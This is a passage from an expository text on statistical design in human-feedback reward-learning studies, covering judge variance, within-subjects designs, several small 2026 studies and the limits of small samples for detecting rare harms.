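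$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{J} + \frac{3^2}{J \times S}}$$

| Judges | Seeds per judge | Training runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 1.5 |

Five runs with five different judges give a smaller error than 100 runs with one judge. A researcher with one judge and three seeds sees only the variation between seeds, and would report an error of about 1.7 points when the real error is 4.4. When the judge is a program, as in the RLSF experiments, varying the seeds is enough to describe the results, because the same program would judge the next run.

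*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses the design in the last row. Eight participants rated recordings of simulated robots, and the researchers trained five reward models from each person's ratings and a separate agent from each model. They averaged each participant's five runs before averaging over participants, so the spread between people stays visible. Participants chose how many levels their rating scale had, and used between 4 and 12. Despite this variation, the agents learned faster and scored higher than agents trained on the same people's ratings with an older method.

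### How researchers test with people in 2026

Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of the literature from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms for learning from preferences had been validated with participants other than the authors. Four studies from 2026 illustrate what tests with outside participants look like now.

| Study | Participants | What each person did | Standard to judge by |
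|---|---|---|---|
| Kharyal and colleagues | 8 | 100 ratings for one or both of two robot tasks | A quality scale with as many levels as the person wanted |
| Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED* | 25, from a university campus | Six comparisons per task with each of three methods | Written instructions, such as avoiding asphalt roads |
| Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions* | 12 | Ten comparisons for each of two tasks, with each of four versions | Four stated objectives |
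| Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* | 30, recruited online | Ratings of videos of trained agents | A written specification |

None of these samples is large, and the researchers get more out of them through the design. Tung and colleagues and Merker and colleagues had every participant try every version, which is called a *within-subjects* design. It removes the differences between people from the comparison. Suppose that workload scores differ between people with a standard deviation of 2, because some people find everything tiring, and that each person's score also varies with a standard deviation of 1 from one occasion to the next. The standard error of the difference between two methods is then

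$$\text{separate groups of 12: } \sqrt{\frac{2\,(2^2+1^2)}{12}} \approx 0.91 \qquad \text{the same 12 people: } \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1^2}{12}} \approx 0.41$$

With separate groups, researchers would need 60 people per method to match the precision of 12 people who try both.

The study by Merker and colleagues compares the same people under different conditions and also compares two separate groups. Its robot asks about aspects of a task that earlier teaching had covered poorly, and in two of the four versions it also tells the person which aspect to watch. Within the same 12 people, this explanation clearly lowered the workload (p = 0.002). The researchers also compared these participants with 12 people from an earlier study who had guided a robot arm by hand. The average workload was 17.4 for answering questions and 24.2 for guiding the arm, but with two separate groups this difference was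 not statistically significant (p = 0.205). Only the difference in physical effort was statistically significant.

People who try several versions get better or more tired as they go, so Tung and colleagues randomized the order. Practice before the main task also helps, since people are still learning the scale when they give their first answers. The psychiatrists rated examples together for 90 minutes before they began, and Merker and colleagues showed their participants three movements that met all the objectives.

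Online participants may click without watching. Qian and colleagues kept only responses that passed attention checks, and did not tell participants which method had produced an agent. Their 30 participants were split between two games, so each agent had at most 15 raters. In one game, the agent had to keep out of hazardous zones while carrying supplies. The published percentages correspond to 13 agents trained with the new method. Ten of them followed this safety rule perfectly by a programmed count, while eight received the top mark from every participant. One person giving a 4 instead of a 5 is enough to produce this difference, so human ratings can differ from a program's count even with a written rule and attention checks.

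### When the right answer is known

Tung et al. and Merker et al. told participants what should matter in the robot's behavior, so the researchers could compute how closely the reward learned from a person's answers matched the intended one. In *CRED*, the computer generates new surroundings in which paths differ in informative ways. In a task where a robot arm had to avoid passing over electronics, the median correlation with the intended reward after six comparisons was 0.97, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two older methods. The lead over the method that reached 0.75 was not statistically significant, so 25 participants were too few to settle even this comparison.

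When a study has a known correct answer, disagreement with that answer counts as error. Some participants' results in the electronics task were far from the rest, and the researchers suggest that these people may not have followed the instructions. This is plausible, but the design provides no way to distinguish a careless participant from one who thought a short pass over a phone was acceptable. One of Merker and colleagues' participants was unsure how much priority to give the aspect the robot had named, and another preferred to balance all the objectives, remarks that would be findings in a study of what people consider safe.

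Within-subjects designs also cancel out differences in strictness between people. This helps researchers compare two interfaces, but a study of how much people's ideas of safety differ would need to measure those differences.

### Questions that small studies can answer

Small studies are well suited to showing that something is possible. One contractor's sketches were enough to show that a network can learn from imagined video how far an agent is from danger.

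Small studies can also compare two ways of asking for feedback, as in the figures on explanations, if each person tries both. They give usable estimates of human time. One judge may need about eight seconds per pair of clips and another five or fifteen, but planners can still tell whether the work will take an hour or a month. The estimate of 110 days for a careful Pong agent would lead to the same decision even if it were off by a factor of three.

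### Questions that they cannot answer

Small studies cannot rule out rare harms, because n trials without an accident show with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3/n. If people watched 60 drives and judged every one safe, up to 4.9% of the agent's drives could still be unsafe. To show with the same confidence that an agent has fewer than one accident in 10,000 drives, they would have to watch 30,000 drives without an accident, which takes 250 hours at 30 seconds each. Researchers can reduce the viewing time by making dangerous clips on purpose, as ReQueST does, but this tests only whether judges recognise the dangers somebody thought of and doesn't measure how often other dangers occur.

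Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated movements because a real arm carrying out arbitrary movements is unsafe without a filter, and a filter would have kept participants from seeing the unacceptable movements. They cite work that found reward models trained on filtered data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

The bound applies to people as well as to clips. If all 12 participants in a study accept a manoeuvre, up to 22% of the population they come from might still reject it. With 25 participants, the figure is 11%. These figures hold only if the participants are a random sample of that population. The people in these studies were mostly young: Tung and colleagues' participants were aged 20 to 39, and Merker and colleagues' had an average age of 23.8. Neither group can represent an 80-year-old pedestrian's view of how close a car may pass. Kharyal and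 colleagues warn that feedback for a deployed system should come from a diverse group, so that the system does not favour one part of the population.

Short studies can also miss a decline that comes later in training. Merker and colleagues' participants answered ten questions per task, and the explanations helped. In simulations with more questions and one poorly taught aspect, the benefit peaked early and then declined. The simulated person attended only to the aspect the robot had named, so the answers contained nothing about how to balance it against the others.

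Kharyal and colleagues expect people to adjust their standards as an agent improves, so their method lets the rating scale change during training. It splits poor behaviour into fine levels at first and merges them once better behaviour appears. They tested this version only with simulated ratings. The eight participants rated a fixed set of recordings, so the study does not show how people's ratings would shift as an agent learns. Researchers could separate changes in the agent from changes in the judges by asking people who rated the agent during training to rate early and late recordings again, in random order and in one sitting. If the early recordings receive lower ratings than they did the first time, the judges have become stricter.
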